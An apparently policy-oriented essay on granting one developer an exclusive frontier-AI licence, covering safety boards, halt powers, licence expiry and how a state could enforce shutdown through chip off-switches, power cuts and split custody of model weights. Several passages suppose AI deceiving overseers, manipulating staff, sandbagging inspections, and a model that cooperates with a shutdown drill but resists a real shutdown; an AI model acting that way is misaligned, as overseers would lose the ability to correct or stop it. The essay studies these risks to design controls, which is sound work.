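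Each model would face checkpoints before and after its main training, before the project's staff could use it, and before it gained access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, engineers would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. The model could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If that meant four votes out of five, two doubtful members could block the step. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so a strict board would probably have to halt the project, perhaps for a long time.

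The project would also report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a dangerous capability from a set list, and whenever effective compute grew by a set factor. Company policies at the time set this factor from two (OpenAI) to six (Google DeepMind). A tenfold increase would trigger three reports at a factor of two and one at a factor of six. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like the one American agencies set up in 1959 for threats to national security. In its first year, that channel cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

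Any engineer who feared an imminent disaster could halt a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. A saboteur could misuse this power to halt training, but a false alarm that lasts an hour would do much less harm than a missed warning.

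Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to an expert panel anonymously, through a representative. A special inspector general could check whether the project's safety methods worked. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, but would not decide whether to accept it. Another office would track foreign developers' progress, because the project's own staff might exaggerate it to justify going faster.

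This plan protects much better against carelessness than against a president who wants to misuse the project. The president would appoint the board, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power largely out of scope. Under the plan, the project would prepare for an attempted coup by its own staff, perhaps with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but a president who supported the coup would not order either. The White House removed CAISI's director within four days, so a careful legislature would also want to protect board members from dismissal, though American courts might not allow that.

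The statute could also bar the licensee from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest in their note for Forethought. A private American licensee might challenge the ban as a violation of free speech. A public licensee would have little need for lobbyists, because its managers would already have ministers' attention. Either kind of licensee could influence voters through its models' answers to political questions, so inspectors would have to test the models for political bias as well as danger.

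### Sharing what the licensee builds

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a single project to pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) and safety testing. The project would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as capable as its best. These companies would compete on price and quality, and might adapt the models for different users, such as hospitals or engineers. The public would have more choice, and the project would have fewer customers of its own and less influence over them.

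This division of work has become harder to defend since it was proposed. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. If private companies did that work, they might produce the dangerous capabilities the licence was meant to confine to one place, and the state would have to supervise every company. If the project did this work instead, the companies would have much less to compete on. A workable statute would probably let companies make modest changes to a finished model and require approval for anything that made it substantially more capable.

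Hadshar and Davidson make another proposal, meant for markets with several developers, that could also be used with a sole licence. The leading developer would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, the models on sale would be about a year old. If AI sped up research so much that effective compute grew tenfold a month, the models on sale would be about a month old. At that pace, a rule requiring release after a fixed delay of one year would leave everyone else with a trillionth of the leader's effective compute, so limiting the gap in compute is much safer than limiting the delay.

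If the licensee sold its model's weights, a buyer could continue training the model until it reached the frontier, so the ban on unlicensed development would have to count the computation already used to train it. Thieves could also copy the weights from the least secure buyer, and nobody could recall the stolen copies. Each sale would therefore need the safety board's approval, but if the board refused every sale, nothing would limit the licensee's lead.

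Another proposal would require the developer to offer cheap access to models close to its best, running them on its own computers. Keeping the models there is safer because the developer could cut off a dangerous user. The statute would have to fix the price, as Louisiana did for its slaughterhouse, or the developer could charge so much that the duty had no effect. Companies that came to depend on these duties would have good reason to resist if a later government tried to repeal them.

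### Ending the licence

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers how to end a treaty that limits training computation. None of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements Finke looked at set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly had rules for a state that wanted to leave early.

An expiry date is easy to verify, but it will arrive whether or not AI has become safer. Developers can prepare to expand as soon as it passes, and they know when to lobby. A period without accidents is poor evidence that AI has become safer, because the restrictions may have prevented accidents. Somebody who wanted the restrictions to continue might cause an accident. Under a sole licence, the licensee would benefit from an accident at any other company that hoped to enter the field.

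Finke considers progress in safety the most accurate condition, though it is harder to judge. In one experiment, researchers paid people to try to make a model give harmful answers. After about 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A restriction set to end on the first result would have ended too early.

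Because nobody yet knows the right conditions, Finke proposes that the treaty create an organisation to draft them within five years. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the member states could not agree by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A state could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

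Five years would be too long for the first term of a sole licence, because the licence, unlike a treaty that restrains every developer, enriches one of them for as long as it lasts. Two or three years would be safer. The state should renew the licence only if new evidence from outsiders shows that the danger remains and that one developer is still handling it better than several could.

The state could also end the exclusive licence and move to ordinary licensing if inspectors learned to verify several developers' work reliably. If the licensee's models kept escaping control for reasons nobody understood, the state should stop all frontier development, including the licensee's.

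The licence might expire before legislators agreed on what should follow it, so the statute would need a default. Automatic renewal would give the licensee a reason to delay the decision, and opening the market automatically would do the same for companies waiting to enter. A better default would let the licensee keep running its approved models but forbid anyone to train a more capable one until the legislature decided. The licensee would then have a reason to want a decision, although foreign developers would gain ground in the meantime.

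### Revocation and investors' money

A licence that the state can easily end is safer for the public but riskier for investors. Bostrom's plan for a single company is meant to let the government halt dangerous research while protecting the company from seizure. These aims are partly compatible, because a state can promise never to take a company's data centres and still reserve the right to license a competitor.

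However, much of the company's value would depend on having no competitor. In the worked example from the commercial case, a monopolist's earnings before training costs fall from 1,600 to 711 when a second firm enters. Investors who expected a competitor soon would want their money back quickly. To recover $100 billion for its investors, before interest, a company has to earn $5 billion a year over 20 years, or about $33 billion a year over three years. A short licence for a private company would therefore mean high prices or large public subsidies.

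The state could share the risk by promising in the statute to buy the licensee's chips and buildings at a fair price if the licence ended early. The statute could also rule out compensation for lost monopoly profits. In *Butchers' Union*, the Supreme Court held that a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health. But investors in an AI company might still want a treaty or contract that made revocation expensive, and a government that would owe hundreds of billions of dollars could easily persuade itself that the danger was tolerable.

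Some of Bostrom's safeguards would also make it physically harder to end the licence. A company with data centres abroad might carry on there after losing its American licence. Foreign governments that held keys to its American data centres might mistake an honest revocation for a seizure and cut off services that hospitals relied on. Bostrom also suggests that the company lobby against nationalisation, but it could not do so under a ban on political spending.

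A publicly funded licensee would have no investors to reassure, so the state could keep the licence short and revoke it at little expense. But there would also be no investors to resist a government that wanted to misuse the project. It would be hard to write a statute that protected the company from such a government while still letting a good one close it.

### What would make a powerful licensee obey

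A regulator's orders are effective because police, courts and banks will enforce them. If the licensee's AI could break into the regulator's computers and design weapons that no army could match, the licensee could ignore an order to stop. It probably wouldn't need to refuse openly, because it could give inspectors a weaker model to test, or persuade ministers that stopping would let a foreign rival win. If the armed forces relied on its systems, it could also warn them that a shutdown would disrupt their operations.

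According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the less the leading project relied on outsiders during a rapid acceleration of AI progress, the more power it would gain. Today's developers need other companies' chips and electricity, as well as staff, investors and customers. To keep control, a state has to turn some of these needs into an effective veto over the licensee while the licensee still has them.

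A regulator could stop a licensee most directly through its chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes chips with a special processor that needs a continuing supply of certificates signed by an outside party. If that party were the regulator, it could stop the chips from working by no longer signing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design that would be harder to disable, in which thousands of security blocks spread across each chip each control an essential piece of its circuitry. According to that paper, enforcement of this kind is largely theoretical so far.

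Designing new chips takes years, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Suppose the licensee's computing power doubles every year, and every chip it buys from now on has an off-switch. After three years, the chips without one would provide only an eighth of its computing power, but that would be as much as it has in total today, enough to run a dangerous model. The state would have to buy back or destroy the old chips as well.

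The licensee might also make chips without the switch. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this problem for states that agree to use only chips that enforce shared rules. A state with its own chip industry could leave the agreement only gradually, giving the others time to react. A licence could preserve the same warning time by forbidding the licensee to own a chip factory.

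Whoever controls the off switch for AI chips would have enormous power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no government, supplier or regulator should have sole authority over it, and warns that even allies may avoid chips that somebody else can turn off. Dividing the authority makes abuse harder but slows the response to an emergency.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity needs no new technology. It would work best against a huge training run on the public grid, and much less well against a data centre with its own generators or a copy of the model running abroad. It would also interrupt every service the data centre provided, which would make ministers hesitate.

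Split custody would protect the model rather than the hardware. In Forethought's international plan, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among nine founding states, and six would have to agree to unlock them. If each state independently had a 10% chance of going along with an abuse, the chance of at least six doing so would be about 1 in 16,000. But the states would not be independent, because the United States would hold 52% of the votes and half of the computing power, and could pressure all the others. The plan therefore also gives the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches in the data centres.

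Splitting custody of the weights protects a stored model, but the project has to unlock the model to use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which chips encrypt a model during training and outsiders approve its release. It acknowledges that this would not prevent misuse inside the developer. Forethought proposes split custody only if it proves technically feasible.

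Foreign shareholders are a much weaker check on the licensee. Bostrom expects wide ownership to give powerful people a reason to defend the company's property rights, which might well discourage a government from seizing the company. But if the company were about to gain unmatched power, its shareholders would be about to become much richer, so they would have little reason to restrain it. Their votes and lawsuits would also depend on courts that the licensee could by then ignore. A foreign government with one of the company's data centres on its territory would have more influence, because it could seize the data centre.

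The state could also pay a second developer to stay in reserve. Its staff would practise on the licensee's older models, help inspectors test the newer ones, and take over if the licensee lost its licence. This would make revocation a credible threat. But a reserve team a year behind might be unable to match a licensee whose AI was improving very quickly. A team close enough to do so would effectively be a second frontier developer, and would bring back much of the risk that the licence was meant to remove.

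No state is known to have used any of these controls against a frontier developer that refused to obey. Electricity cuts and reserve suppliers are familiar from other industries, and foreign shareholding is common. But engineers have yet to show that split custody of frontier weights and off-switches built into chips work at full scale against attackers who may have the best AI in the world.

The state would have the best chance of succeeding if it had working controls in place before the licensee became too powerful to control. The safety board could refuse to approve any larger model until the regulator had shut down one of the licensee's data centres without warning and confirmed that no copy of the model was still running elsewhere. A successful test would be limited evidence about the next model, which might be capable enough to recognise a drill and cooperate, then resist a real shutdown.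 The board could also limit how much AI speeds up the project's research. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a 30-fold increase in speed might require at least 30 times as many hours of human review.
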